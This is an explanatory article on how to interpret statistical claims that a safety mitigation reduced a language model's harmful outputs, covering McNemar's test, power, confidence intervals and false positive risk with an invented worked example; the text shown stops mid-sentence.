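# Statistical reporting and false positive risk in safety evaluations that claim fewer harmful outputs

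## What a reported reduction in harmful outputs claims

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes answer dangerous requests with harmful content. Developers measure how often this happens and try to reduce it with mitigations, such as a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), a filter on the output, or further training. If the model gives fewer harmful responses after the change than before it, the write-up reports that the mitigation reduced harmful outputs, often "significantly". In statistics, that word means only that a difference at least as large as the one observed would be unlikely if the mitigation had no effect, with a probability below a threshold that is conventionally 5%. A significant reduction may still be small, or may not exist, and the 5% threshold is not the probability that it doesn't exist.

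Developers' claims of fewer harmful outputs vary widely in precision. Anthropic wrote that safety instructions in its chat site's system prompt strengthened Claude Opus 5's handling of harmful requests, compared with the same model without a system prompt. According to Digital Watch's *New ChatGPT model reduces unsafe replies by up to 80%*, OpenAI reported that undesired responses in sensitive conversations fell by 65% to 80% after an update. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude 4 1 System Card* reports a harmless response rate of 98.76% (±0.29%) for Claude Opus 4.1 and includes the previous model's rate for comparison.

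### The usual experiment

An evaluator collects requests that a safe model should not fulfill. The model answers each request without the mitigation and again with it. A judge, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model, labels each response harmful or not. The harm rate is the share of responses labeled harmful, and a statistical test compares the rate without the mitigation to the rate with it.

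The harm rate depends on choices made at every step. OpenAI built one of its test sets for GPT-5.6 around cases that its existing models still handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A harm rate of 15% on such a set reflects the selection of cases as much as the model's behavior. The rate also depends on how harm is defined. *SafeTune* (d'Aloisio, Williams and colleagues, 2026) counts a response as harmful only if it is unsafe, on topic and of practical use, so a model can lower its harm rate by rambling as well as by refusing.

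The study is a useful example because it is short and its limits are easy to see. The team first gave 137 harmful requests to four small models, three times each, and a fine-tuned language model judged the answers. Qwen3.5 0.8B did worst, with 46.7% of its responses judged harmful. The team then ran a search program on that model, trying different sampling settings and three candidate system prompts to find combinations that scored low on harm and high on relevance. The final comparison between the plain and the tuned model used two requests, one for help with a fake banking site and one for help with making bullets. The team repeated the whole procedure ten times for each request. The drop in harm was statistically significant for both requests on a rank-based test, with a large effect size.

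The abstract's claim that SafeTune "significantly reduces the rate of harmful responses" from this model rests on repeated tests of two requests. Ten repetitions help estimate SafeTune's effect on those two requests, but provide almost no information about its effect on any other. d'Aloisio and colleagues list the single model, the two prompts and the automated judging as limitations.

### An invented example

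This example is invented because real evaluations are too complicated to learn from. An evaluator gives a model 400 harmful requests, once before a mitigation and once after it, and a judge labels all 800 responses.

| | Harmful after | Not harmful after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful before | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Not harmful before | 27 | 313 | 340 |
| Total | 42 | 358 | 400 |

The harm rate falls from 15% (60 of 400 responses) to 10.5% (42 of 400), a drop of 4.5 percentage points, or 30% in relative terms.

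The two rates alone don't show that results worsened on 27 requests. The mitigation may not have caused this. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request today and comply with it tomorrow even if nothing has changed. Some of the 45 improvements may well be due to chance too. The claimed reduction therefore depends on whether a split of 45 to 27 is more uneven than chance alone would plausibly produce.

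To judge that, statisticians start with the null hypothesis, which is that the harm rate is the same with and without the mitigation. If it holds, each changed label was as likely to change for the worse as for the better, so the 72 changed labels should split roughly 36 to 36. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a difference at least as large as the one observed, usually in either direction. McNemar's test, the usual one for paired yes-or-no data, uses only the 72 changed labels and gives a p-value of about 0.034. That is under 0.05, so the evaluator may call the difference "significant".

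*Enmo Safety* (2026) uses an exact version of the same test in a much smaller experiment, which compares Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without an external layer of safety checks on 25 items per benchmark. Compared with the bare model, the evolved version of the layer fixed three items and broke two. The p-value is 1.0 because five changes cannot split more evenly. Compared with the layer's initial version, the evolved one fixed two items and broke none. The p-value is 0.5 because two changes would go the same way half the time by chance, like two tossed coins. No result with only two changed items could have been significant, since significance requires at least six, all in the same direction.

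A small p-value can also have causes other than a working mitigation. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, treat the p-value as a measure of how well the data fit every assumption behind the calculation, including the null hypothesis. In the invented example, the evaluator also assumes that the 400 requests are independent, that the judge is as accurate on the new responses as on the old ones, and that nobody tried five mitigations and reported only the best. A p-value of 0.034 means that the data would be unusual if the null hypothesis and all these other assumptions were true, but it does not show that the null hypothesis is the one that is false.

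### Errors, power and intervals

A type I error is declaring an effect that doesn't exist, and a type II error is failing to detect one that does. Researchers set the type I error rate before they collect data, by choosing the significance threshold. At a 5% threshold, about one in twenty ineffective mitigations will look significant if the test's assumptions hold. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) stress that this rate describes the procedure over many uses and does not apply to any single result. Researchers can calculate the p-value only after the evaluation, because it depends on the data.

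Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size if it exists. It increases with the number of prompts and the size of the effect. Researchers often plan for 80% power, but Greenland and colleagues calculate that two studies of the same real effect, each with 80% power, will both reach significance only 64% of the time. In another 32% of cases only one will, and readers will probably see a contradiction even though the results differ by chance.

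The p-value also doesn't measure the size of the reduction. To judge that size, an evaluator needs a standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value by chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the prompts in an evaluation as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population. The standard error of a rate r measured once on each of n independent prompts is then √(r(1 − r)/n). For the invented model before the mitigation, with r = 0.15 and n = 400, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points.

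A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The interval for the harm rate is therefore 11.5% to 18.5% before the mitigation and 7.5% to 13.5% afterwards. The overlap between these intervals does not prove that the difference is not significant, and Greenland and colleagues list that inference among their common mistakes. The comparison needs an interval for the difference itself. For the drop of 4.5 points, with the pairing taken into account, that interval runs from about 0.4 to 8.6 points.

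This interval is much more informative than "p = 0.034". The data are compatible with a mitigation that does almost nothing and with one that more than halves the harm rate. The 95% needs to be interpreted as carefully as the 5% above. If evaluators built such intervals repeatedly and every assumption held, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. To give a probability that this particular interval contains the true value, an evaluator would have to add assumptions about which effects were plausible before the evaluation.

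### Two probabilities that readers confuse

Someone deciding whether to rely on a mitigation usually wants to know the false positive risk, which is the probability that there is no real effect given the result observed. A significance test provides only a p-value and the type I error rate, which is the probability of getting a significant result when there is no real effect and is 5% by design.

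Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, uses a screening test for mild cognitive impairment to explain the difference between a test's false positive rate and the share of its positive results that are wrong. In the example, doctors screen 10,000 people, of whom 100 have the condition. The test detects 80 of those 100. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 people without the condition, which adds 495 false positives. In all, 575 people test positive, and 495 of them, or 86%, do not have the condition.

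A mitigation that does nothing corresponds to a person without the condition. The 5% is then the type I error rate, the 80% is the power, and the 86% is the false positive risk. The share of people who have the condition corresponds to the prior probability, which is how probable a real effect was before anyone saw the data. The 86% figure doesn't carry over to language models, because it results from the rarity of the condition, and a developer who tests a mitigation presumably thinks it has a better than one in a hundred chance of working. But in both cases, the false positive risk can't be calculated from the 5% alone. In the invented example, calculating it from p = 0.034 also requires assuming a prior probability and the size of effect that a working mitigation would have.

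Greenland and colleagues make the point more bluntly, without using a prior. If the mitigation does nothing, an evaluator who announces a reduction has a 100% chance of being wrong, not 5%. The 5% is how often the test would lead to such an announcement when the mitigation does nothing.

Changing names for false positive risk add to the confusion. In 2014 Colquhoun called it the false discovery rate and, in one place, the false positive rate, which is a common name for the type I error rate. Colquhoun (2017), in *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values*, renamed it false positive risk, partly because specialists in multiple comparisons already used "false discovery rate" for something else. Readers of older papers therefore have to check how each one defines the term.

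Experienced researchers and teachers also make this mistake. Lytsy and colleagues reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misreadings in every group, including teachers of statistics. In a widely copied 1986 survey, Michael Oakes showed 70 academic psychologists a significant result and six false statements about it. Between 60% and 86% of them accepted each of three of these statements. One of the six was the mistake discussed here, that the result gives the probability of being wrong in rejecting the null hypothesis. When another team gave methodology instructors the same statements, 80% got at least one wrong. The exact percentages are uncertain, because Lytsy and colleagues also found surveys with unclear questions and a few with wrong answer keys.

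### Four views on reporting

Statisticians and evaluators disagree about what the evaluator with the 400 prompts should publish. Some would keep the significance test but use paired comparisons and accurate standard errors, so that false alarms are no more common than the threshold allows. Miller's recommendations fit this approach. Colquhoun would drop the word "significant" and report with each p-value the prior probability a reader would need to bring the false positive risk down to, say, 5%, a method called reverse-Bayes. Others would estimate the harm rates themselves, using an explicit statistical model of how prompts and responses vary, and report a range of plausible effects instead of a verdict. Still others think these changes address the wrong problem, because a judge that mislabels responses can distort the result more than chance does. The disagreement comes down to four questions: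 how much uncertainty a single run leaves out, whether related prompts count as separate evidence, how to treat the best of several variants, and which prior odds and consequences of error to assume.

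## The case for controlling error rates with well-built tests

A developer who has spent months on a mitigation is poorly placed to judge how likely it was to work, but a significance test doesn't require that judgment. The evaluator fixes a type I error rate before seeing the data, usually 5%, and announces a reduction only if the p-value falls below it. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who developed much of the theory in the 1930s, defended tests as rules of behavior. Someone who follows such a rule can't tell which of their conclusions are wrong, but knows how often it will lead them to announce an effect when there is none.

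If developers test 100 mitigations that do nothing, about five of the results will be significant at the 5% level. With a two-sided test, roughly half of those will point to more harm, which leaves two or three false claims of a reduction. This number doesn't depend on anyone's prior opinion of the mitigations, so a regulator could hold every company to one threshold without first debating how promising each company's ideas were. That is an advantage in a field where the people who evaluate a model often work for the company that sells it.

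A test's 5% false alarm rate holds only if its standard error is right. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing (2026), who found that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. A test that should raise false alarms 5% of the time raises them about 24% of the time if its standard error is 40% too small, and 43% of the time if it is 60% too small. People who defend significance testing therefore put much of their effort into building tests whose actual error rates match the stated ones.

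An evaluator can check this by running the test where no real difference exists. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes such a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. In the invented example, the evaluator could give the unmodified model the 400 requests twice and compare the two sets of labels. If many such comparisons were significant much more often than one time in twenty, something would be wrong with the test.

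### Miller's framework

Miller, who works at Anthropic, gave this view its first full statement for language models in 2024, turning earlier complaints about the field's habits into a procedure. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, credits Dror and colleagues with showing in 2018 that language-processing papers routinely ignored or misused significance tests, and Card and colleagues with showing in 2020 that many standard test sets were too small for the effects that papers claimed.

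The procedure has five parts. Evaluators should report a standard error with every score, and use a larger, "clustered" one when questions come in related groups. They should reduce noise by sampling several answers to each question, or by using the model's probabilities for the possible answers. They should compare two models question by question. Before running an evaluation, they should calculate the smallest difference it can detect.

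Miller illustrates the procedure with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought scores about 3 points higher on two of three benchmarks, and Galleon scores 2.5 points higher on the third. Only Galleon's lead is hard to explain by chance, though a reader who counts wins would pick Dreadnought. The 95% interval for Galleon's lead runs from 1.2 to 3.8 points, while the intervals for both of Dreadnought's leads include zero.

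The framework was written for capability tests, where an answer is right or wrong. A harm label is also a yes-or-no score, so the formulas apply to it too. The main complication is that harm rates are often close to zero, where the formulas are least reliable.

Software now does most of the arithmetic. With one function call, the evalci library takes a table with one row per question and model and returns a difference, an interval and a p-value. Chandrahas used it on the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark with 14,042 questions. After a correction for the number of comparisons, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant. Safety researchers have started to use the same methods. *Safety Game* (2025), which steers a model's choice among fixed answers without retraining it, reports McNemar's test and a power analysis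 on a benchmark of 11,435 questions. This is still unusual, and Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics.

### Pairing in the invented example

In the invented example, the harm rate fell from 15% to 10.5% on the same 400 requests. An unpaired test does not account for this pairing and treats the responses as two separate groups of 400. With a standard error of 2.36 points, the drop of 4.5 points is 1.91 standard errors from zero (z = 1.91), which gives a p-value of about 0.056. This is above the usual 0.05 threshold, so the evaluator could not call the reduction significant.

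McNemar's test uses the 45 requests that improved and the 27 that got worse:

z = (45 − 27)/√72 = 2.12, p ≈ 0.034

Under the null hypothesis, each of the 72 changed labels is independently as likely to be an improvement as a deterioration. If an improvement counts as +1 and a deterioration as −1, each label has a variance of 1, so the total has a variance of 72 and a standard deviation of √72, or about 8.5.

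The paired test gives a smaller p-value because some requests are more likely than others to get a harmful answer, with or without the mitigation. The unpaired standard error allows for the possibility that one version of the model received more of these requests by chance, which cannot happen when both versions receive identical requests. This variation between requests matters in the example, where fifteen requests drew harmful responses from both versions, but only about six would have done so if the two sets of labels had been unrelated.

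The variance of a paired difference is the unpaired variance minus 2Cov/n, where Cov is the covariance between the two versions' scores, which measures how much they rise and fall together across prompts. In the example, pairing removes about 20% of the variance, so an evaluator who used separate groups would need about 498 requests in each, instead of 400, to get the same precision.

That saving is modest because pairing can't remove the randomness in each response. The scores before and after the mitigation have a correlation of only 0.2. In one of Miller's examples, where the correlation is 0.5, pairing removes a third of the variance. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), pairing alone leaves a standard error of about 4 points on a benchmark of 164 questions, and also averaging several responses to each question reduces it to between 1 and 2.

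Readers can use a paired test only if the evaluator publishes results for individual prompts, or at least the counts of changed labels. Chandrahas had to compare the nine models with an unpaired test because only their overall scores were public. Similarly, someone who knows only that a harm rate fell from 15% to 10.5% on 400 prompts can calculate the unpaired p-value of 0.056 but not the paired p-value of 0.034. The evaluator could report the two counts of changed labels, 45 and 27, in half a sentence.

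McNemar's test also comes in several versions, and they don't quite agree:

| Test applied to the invented example | p-value |
|---|---|
| Unpaired comparison of the two rates | 0.056 |
| McNemar, basic formula | 0.034 |
| McNemar, mid-p | 0.034 |
| McNemar, exact | 0.044 |
| McNemar, with continuity correction | 0.045 |

The exact version adds up coin-toss probabilities instead of using a bell curve, and the mid-p version does the same but counts only half the probability of the observed split. The continuity correction shrinks the difference slightly because counts are whole numbers. The evalci library uses the exact version when fewer than 25 labels changed and the continuity correction otherwise, so it would print 0.045 here.

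All four paired versions fall below 0.05, but the example is as close to that threshold as it could be. With 72 changed labels, a split of 44 to 28 would give p = 0.059 on the basic formula. A shared rule has to name the test as well as the threshold, and the evaluator has to commit to it before seeing the labels. If the evaluator picks one of the five rows after seeing them all, the type I error rate is no longer 5%.

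### Power, and how little of it most safety benchmarks have

A test that rarely raises false alarms may also miss most real effects. Evaluators can check for this in advance by calculating the minimum detectable effect, which is usually the smallest effect that the test would detect 80% of the time. For a paired test, the formula in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) amounts to

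minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × √(d/n)

where n is the number of prompts and d is the share of them whose label changes. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% threshold, and 0.84, for 80% power. In the invented example d is 72/400, or 0.18, and the minimum detectable effect is 5.9 points. The evaluator found a drop of 4.5. If that were the true size of the effect, a test like this one would detect it only about 56% of the time.

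Because the formula includes d, the same benchmark can be sensitive enough for one comparison but not for another. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* compares ways of improving models that answer questions about videos. One technique gained 3.0 points and another gained 3.5, but the 3.0-point gain was more informative because that technique changed far fewer answers.

Adding prompts always makes it easier to detect a real difference. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference would take about 969 questions under plausible assumptions, and suggests that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000. Sampling more answers to each question also helps, up to a point. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, sampling ten answers to each instead of one cuts the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

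Safety evaluators face a harder version of this problem because serious harm is often rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a mitigation that halves the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. On AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, that means about five harmful responses before the mitigation and two or three after. Counts this small often differ by that much through chance alone. Kaur puts the power to detect this reduction at 22.6% for AdvBench and 18.7% for HarmBench, which has 400 requests. Even the largest of the eight test sets compared, with 2,100 questions, reaches only 59.3%. For 80% power, an evaluator would need about 3,679 prompts per model version with a one-sided test, which looks only for a reduction, or 4,670 with a two-sided test.

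These figures assume a harm rate of 1%, which Kaur took from the sparse published estimates, and they treat the two versions of the model as independent groups. If the harm rate is 8% instead, four of the eight test sets have enough power to detect a halving.

Pairing would reduce the number of prompts needed, but AdvBench and HarmBench would still be too small. In the best case, a mitigation halves the 1% rate and never makes a response worse. An exact one-sided test would then need at least five improvements to reach significance. This mitigation produces about five improvements per thousand prompts, so an 80% chance of seeing at least five would require roughly 1,300 prompts, two and a half times as many as AdvBench has.

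A benchmark that is too small for comparing two models may still put a useful upper limit on one model's harm rate. Kaur calculates that if a model gives no harmful responses to 520 prompts, we can be 95% confident that its harm rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.57%. This result would give a developer good grounds for claiming a low harm rate, but much weaker grounds for claiming that the latest mitigation lowered it.

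### Why significant results from weak tests look too good

Low power also inflates the estimates that reach significance. In the invented example, 45 to 27 is the most even split of 72 changed labels that counts as significant, and it corresponds to a drop of 4.5 points. If the true drop is only 3 points and 72 labels change again, the test will detect the drop a little over a quarter of the time, and whenever it does, the estimate will be at least one and a half times the true drop.

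The same thing happens with Kaur's rare harms. On 400 prompts, a fall from 1% to 0.5% means two harmful responses instead of four, on average. A difference of two responses would not be significant on any standard test at that sample size. Any observed reduction that is significant must therefore be larger than the true one.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites Card and colleagues on this kind of exaggeration in language benchmarks. It is most harmful when developers publish only their significant results, because the estimates that were too low are then not published to offset those that were too high. If the evaluator in the invented example would not have reported a p-value of 0.06, readers should expect the 30% relative reduction to shrink when someone repeats the evaluation on new requests. A larger evaluation reduces the problem, because even an underestimate of a real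 effect can then be significant.

### Tests and intervals for fewer than 100 prompts

Miller's standard errors rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations roughly follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this approximation works for thousands of questions but usually gives error bars that are much too small for fewer than a few hundred. For example, if a model gives 0 harmful responses to 25 prompts, the formula √(r(1 − r)/n) gives a standard error of exactly zero, as if the evaluator had proved the model perfectly safe. The Wilson interval, an older method that avoids this mistake, runs from 0% to about 13%.

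Arawjo ran a large set of simulations to find out which methods work with 15 to 100 items, and built the recommendations into a Python package called evalstats. For yes-or-no labels such as harmful or not harmful, these are:

- the Wilson interval for a single harm rate,
- the Bonett–Price interval for a paired difference, which adds one imaginary improvement and one imaginary deterioration to the data,
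- the mid-p version of McNemar's test for the p-value.

The ordinary McNemar test keeps false positives below the 5% limit but is too cautious at these sample sizes. When the simulated data contained no real difference, it gave a false positive only 1.0% of the time. The mid-p version gave one 1.9% of the time and detected 33% of the real effects, compared with 28% for the ordinary test.

Arawjo warns against the bootstrap, a popular method that draws thousands of new samples from the observed items and measures how much the result varies between them. In simulations of paired yes-or-no data that included some deliberately extreme cases, the simplest kind of bootstrap produced "95%" intervals that contained the true difference only 63% of the time with 15 items and 89% with 100. On small samples from real benchmarks, the bootstrap did better, at 83% with 15 items and 95.5% with 100, so the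 warning matters most for the smallest evaluations.

The bootstrap fails because it only resamples observed results. In the Enmo Safety comparison, the evolved layer fixed two of 25 items and broke none, so no bootstrap sample could include a broken item and the interval could not extend below zero. But 25 items are far too few to rule out that the new version makes some items worse. The Bonett–Price interval allows for that possibility, and its coverage never fell below 90% in any simulated condition. The evalci library attaches a bootstrap interval to each of its paired tests, so anyone using it on fewer than 100 prompts should calculate the interval another way.

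Well-calibrated methods often leave a small evaluation without a conclusive result. Arawjo compared eight prompts for sorting support tickets, drawing 20 of 120 tickets at random thousands of times. With properly adjusted intervals, 20 tickets were enough to rule out even the worst prompt only 3% of the time, while 80 tickets were enough 97% of the time. This may frustrate evaluators who can't run more prompts, but someone who trusted a chart of the same 20 tickets and picked the prompt with the highest bar would have chosen a worse one than necessary in 43% of the draws.

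Arawjo's paper uses "false positive risk" for what is really the type I error rate. Its recommendations for small samples assume accurate labels, and its larger warning is about automated judges that mislabel responses.

### "It was never meant to"

The standard objection to this approach is that a p-value doesn't measure the probability that the mitigation works. Even if an evaluator pairs the prompts, chooses the right version of McNemar's test, plans for 80% power and reports p = 0.034, the reader still won't know whether to believe the reduction is real.

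Defenders reply that a p-value was never meant to give the probability that a finding is a false alarm. The test limits how often false claims are made over many uses, without relying on anyone's opinion about the mitigation. Calculating that probability would require a prior, and the developer, who is usually best informed about the prior, also has the most to gain from a generous one. Defenders think readers who treat 0.034 as the chance of a false alarm should learn what a p-value is, and that their mistake is no reason to change the method.

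The reply is correct about what p-values are, and it is a good answer to anyone who thinks significance tests are broken. It is much less useful to someone deciding whether to deploy this particular mitigation, because that person isn't running a long series of tests.

The long-run argument also has a gap. Testing at 5% limits how many ineffective mitigations pass, but not the share of published claims that are false. If working mitigations are as rare as the condition in Colquhoun's screening example, most significant results will be false alarms even if companies run every test perfectly. Weak tests increase the share of false alarms because they miss more of the mitigations that work. A regulator who wanted most announced reductions to be real would therefore need some idea of how often the mitigations that companies test work, which is the prior probability that the 5% rule was supposed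 to make unnecessary.

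## The case for converting p-values into a false positive risk

Colquhoun, a pharmacologist at University College London, doubts that better teaching will stop readers from mistaking a p-value for the false positive risk, since statisticians have repeated the correct definition for decades with little effect. *The False Positive Risk* (Colquhoun, 2018) proposes still reporting the p-value and confidence interval, but adding a number that would come closer to what readers think the p-value means.

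The false positive risk is usually much larger than the p-value. When a well-powered experiment gives p = 0.05, Colquhoun puts the risk at 27% if the effect had a 50% chance of being real beforehand, and at 76% if it had a 10% chance.

The argument is older than Colquhoun's version. Berger and Delampady (1987), in *Testing Precise Hypotheses*, considered wide classes of prior assumptions and found that even the ones least favorable to the null hypothesis left it with a probability much larger than the p-value. Berger and Sellke published a similar result the same year. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, applied related reasoning to whole fields of research. Colquhoun's contribution is mostly practical. Most experimenters have no statistician to help them and distrust a full Bayesian analysis, but they can type a p-value into a web calculator.

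### From a p-value to a probability

The calculation uses Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in terms of odds. A mitigation with a 10% chance of working has odds of 1 to 9. The data then multiply those odds:

odds of a real effect after the data = Bayes factor × odds before the data

The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if the mitigation works than if it does nothing. Colquhoun calls it a likelihood ratio, the usual name when both hypotheses specify an exact effect. If B is the Bayes factor and π is the prior probability that the mitigation works, then

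false positive risk = 1 / (1 + B × π/(1 − π))

Suppose the data are nine times as probable if the mitigation works as they are if it doesn't. The false positive risk is then 10% if the prior probability that the mitigation works is 50%, but it rises to 50% if that prior is 10%.

Colquhoun considers 50% the highest prior anyone should assume without hard evidence, because a higher one amounts to claiming to know the answer before the experiment. Colquhoun therefore calls the false positive risk calculated from a 50% prior the minimum false positive risk.

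The prior is a matter of judgment, but the Bayes factor has to be calculated from the data. Its value can be very different depending on whether we treat the data as a significant result or as a p-value of exactly 0.034.

### Counting every result below 0.05

If companies test 1,000 mitigations and 100 of them work, tests with 80% power detect 80 of those 100. The tests also raise false alarms for 5% of the other 900, which is 45. Of the 125 significant results, 45 are false alarms, so the false positive risk is 36%. With only 20% power, the tests detect 20 working mitigations and raise the same 45 false alarms, so the false positive risk is 69%.

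The Bayes factor in this calculation is the power divided by the significance threshold, as Pauker (2005) pointed out in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*. At a threshold of 0.05, it is 16 with 80% power and 4 with 20% power.

This is the right calculation for a regulator who approves every mitigation with a significant result and wants to know how many approvals are mistakes. It is also the only one available before the experiment, when the p-value is unknown. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues, 2015) recommends reporting the odds of correctly to incorrectly rejecting the null hypothesis, including a version calculated before the experiment. For the 1,000 mitigations tested at 80% power, those odds are 80 to 45.

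Ioannidis built a similar model around R, the ratio of real effects to absent ones among everything a field tests. A significant finding is more likely true than false only if power times R exceeds the significance threshold. At 80% power, that requires more than one working mitigation for every 16 that do nothing; at 20% power, more than one for every four.

The model also includes bias, u, which is the share of analyses with no real finding to report that researchers report as findings anyway, for example by choosing a convenient outcome afterwards. If u is 10%, evaluators will report 82 of the 100 working mitigations and about 131 of the 900 useless ones, which raises the false positive risk from 36% to 61%. Competition between teams has a similar effect even without bias. If ten companies independently test every mitigation, and readers hear of a mitigation whenever at least one company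 gets a significant result, the false positive risk is 78%.

The bias term has a large effect, perhaps too large. With u at 10%, even an evaluation that never missed a real effect and never raised a false alarm by chance would have a false positive risk of 47%. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, objected that almost no study can provide strong evidence under the model, so the conclusion that most findings are false is partly circular. Ioannidis pointed out in his 2007 reply that the model's estimates of how often findings are true range from 0.1% to 85%, depending on the kind of study, and that many findings would probably be false even without bias.

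Replication quickly lowers the false positive risk. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*, extended Ioannidis's model to repeated studies. If two independent, unbiased evaluations of a mitigation each have 80% power and both give significant results, the combined Bayes factor is 16 × 16, or 256. With a 10% prior, the false positive risk falls from 36% after one significant result to 3.4% after two.

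### Counting only results like the one observed

When an evaluator reports p = 0.034, readers know that the result was below 0.05 and also that it was not 0.001. A working mitigation would produce p = 0.001 much more often than a useless one would.

Now suppose that 500 of the 1,000 mitigations work and that the tests have 80% power. There will be 400 correct detections and 25 false alarms, so about 6% of the significant results are false. But most of the correct detections have very small p-values. Only about 18 working mitigations will give a p-value between 0.03 and 0.04, along with 5 useless ones, so about 22% of results like the evaluator's are false alarms. If only 100 of the 1,000 mitigations work, the share is about 71%.

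Colquhoun calls the first approach "p-less-than" and the second "p-equals", and argues that only the second is suitable for interpreting a single experiment, because smaller p-values that might have occurred but didn't are irrelevant to what the result means. For p = 0.05 in a well-powered experiment, Colquhoun's 2017 paper gives a false positive risk of 6% under p-less-than and 26% under p-equals if the prior probability of a real effect is 50%. If the prior is 10%, the figures are 36% and 76%.

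Colquhoun calculates the p-equals version by comparing the heights of two probability curves. In the standard example, a t-test compares the averages of two groups of 16 measurements, the real effect, if there is one, equals one standard deviation, and the power is 78%. A p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a test statistic of 2.04. At that point, the curve for a real effect is 0.290 high and the curve for no effect is 0.0526 high. Colquhoun doubles the second height because a useless treatment could just as easily have given −2.04, which has the same p-value. The Bayes factor is therefore 0.290/(2 × 0.0526), or 2.76. Under p-less-than it would be 0.78/0.05, or 15.6.

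The table gives Colquhoun's results for the same experiment at other p-values. The last column uses the reverse calculation explained further down.

| p-value | Bayes factor for a real effect | False positive risk, 50% prior | False positive risk, 10% prior | Prior needed for a 5% false positive risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.8 | 27% | 76% | 87% |
| 0.025 | 6.1 | 14% | 60% | 76% |
| 0.01 | 15 | 6.1% | 37% | 55% |
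| 0.005 | 29 | 3.4% | 24% | 40% |
| 0.001 | 100 | 1.0% | 8.2% | 16% |

Colquhoun is right that a deployer needs the false positive risk for the exact p-value observed, because the deployer is judging a single result. A regulator setting a policy for accepting results needs the risk across all results that meet the threshold. If a developer reports only "p < 0.05", the deployer has to use the regulator's figure, which usually understates the risk for p-values near the threshold.

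However, the p-equals calculation requires the evaluator to specify how large an effect a working mitigation would have, and the result depends heavily on that choice. In the invented example, the test would detect a drop of 5.9 percentage points with 80% power. If a working mitigation achieves that drop, the Bayes factor is about 3.8 and the false positive risk is 21% from a 50% prior. If a working mitigation instead removes 10 of the 15 points, the false positive risk rises to about 86%, because the observed drop of 4.5 points is unlikely if the mitigation does nothing but even less likely if it removes two-thirds of the harm.

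In Colquhoun's own, more extreme example, each group has 64 measurements instead of 16, which raises the power to 99.99%. A real effect would then produce a p-value below 0.001 nearly 99% of the time. A p-value of 0.05 would be 222 times more probable if there were no effect, and the false positive risk would be 99.6%. This is the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, in which a significant result from a very large experiment can favor the null hypothesis. Colquhoun advises entering values that match the experiment's actual power. This matters for evaluators with thousands of prompts, because assuming a large effect could make a modest but real improvement look like evidence that the mitigation does nothing.

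### A bound that doesn't require an effect size

Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001), in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, offer a way around this requirement. Instead of choosing one effect size, they ask how strongly a given p-value could possibly count against the null hypothesis. For any p below 1/e, or about 0.37,

Bayes factor for the null hypothesis ≥ −e × p × ln p

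This Bayes factor is inverted relative to the earlier one. It is how many times more probable the data are if the mitigation does nothing than if it works, so small values favor a real effect.

The formula comes from comparing how p-values are distributed when the mitigation does nothing and when it works. If it does nothing, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally probable, so the probability density is 1 everywhere. If it works, small p-values are more common. The simple curve ξp^(ξ − 1) has that shape when ξ is between 0 and 1, and a smaller ξ pushes more of the p-values toward zero. The observed p-value is most probable when ξ = −1/ln p. The curve's height at p is then 1/(−e × p × ln p), and dividing the null hypothesis's density of 1 by this height gives the bound. When p is above 1/e, no such curve fits better than the flat one, so the p-value provides no evidence against the null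 hypothesis.

For p = 0.034, the bound is 0.3125, so the data are at most 3.2 times as probable if the mitigation works as if it doesn't. If the prior probability that the mitigation works is 50%, the false positive risk is at least 0.3125/1.3125, or 24%. If the prior is 10%, the odds in favor of the null hypothesis start at 9 to 1 and fall to no lower than 2.8 to 1, so the false positive risk is at least 74%.

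"At least" depends on several assumptions. The p-value itself must be valid, with independent requests, consistent judging and no selective reporting. The null hypothesis must be an effect of exactly zero, which some statisticians think is never true. *Reverse‐Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (Held, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) also sets out an assumption about effect sizes. The bound covers p-values from ordinary z-tests as long as the plausible effects are symmetric around a single peak at zero, so that small effects are more plausible than large ones and an increase in harm is as plausible as a reduction of the same size.

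The symmetry is a strange assumption for a safety mitigation. Developers design mitigations to reduce harm, and although some backfire, few people would give both directions equal odds. Held and colleagues also describe a more lenient bound, −e(1 − p)ln(1 − p), which takes the expected direction into account. In the invented example it makes a large difference:

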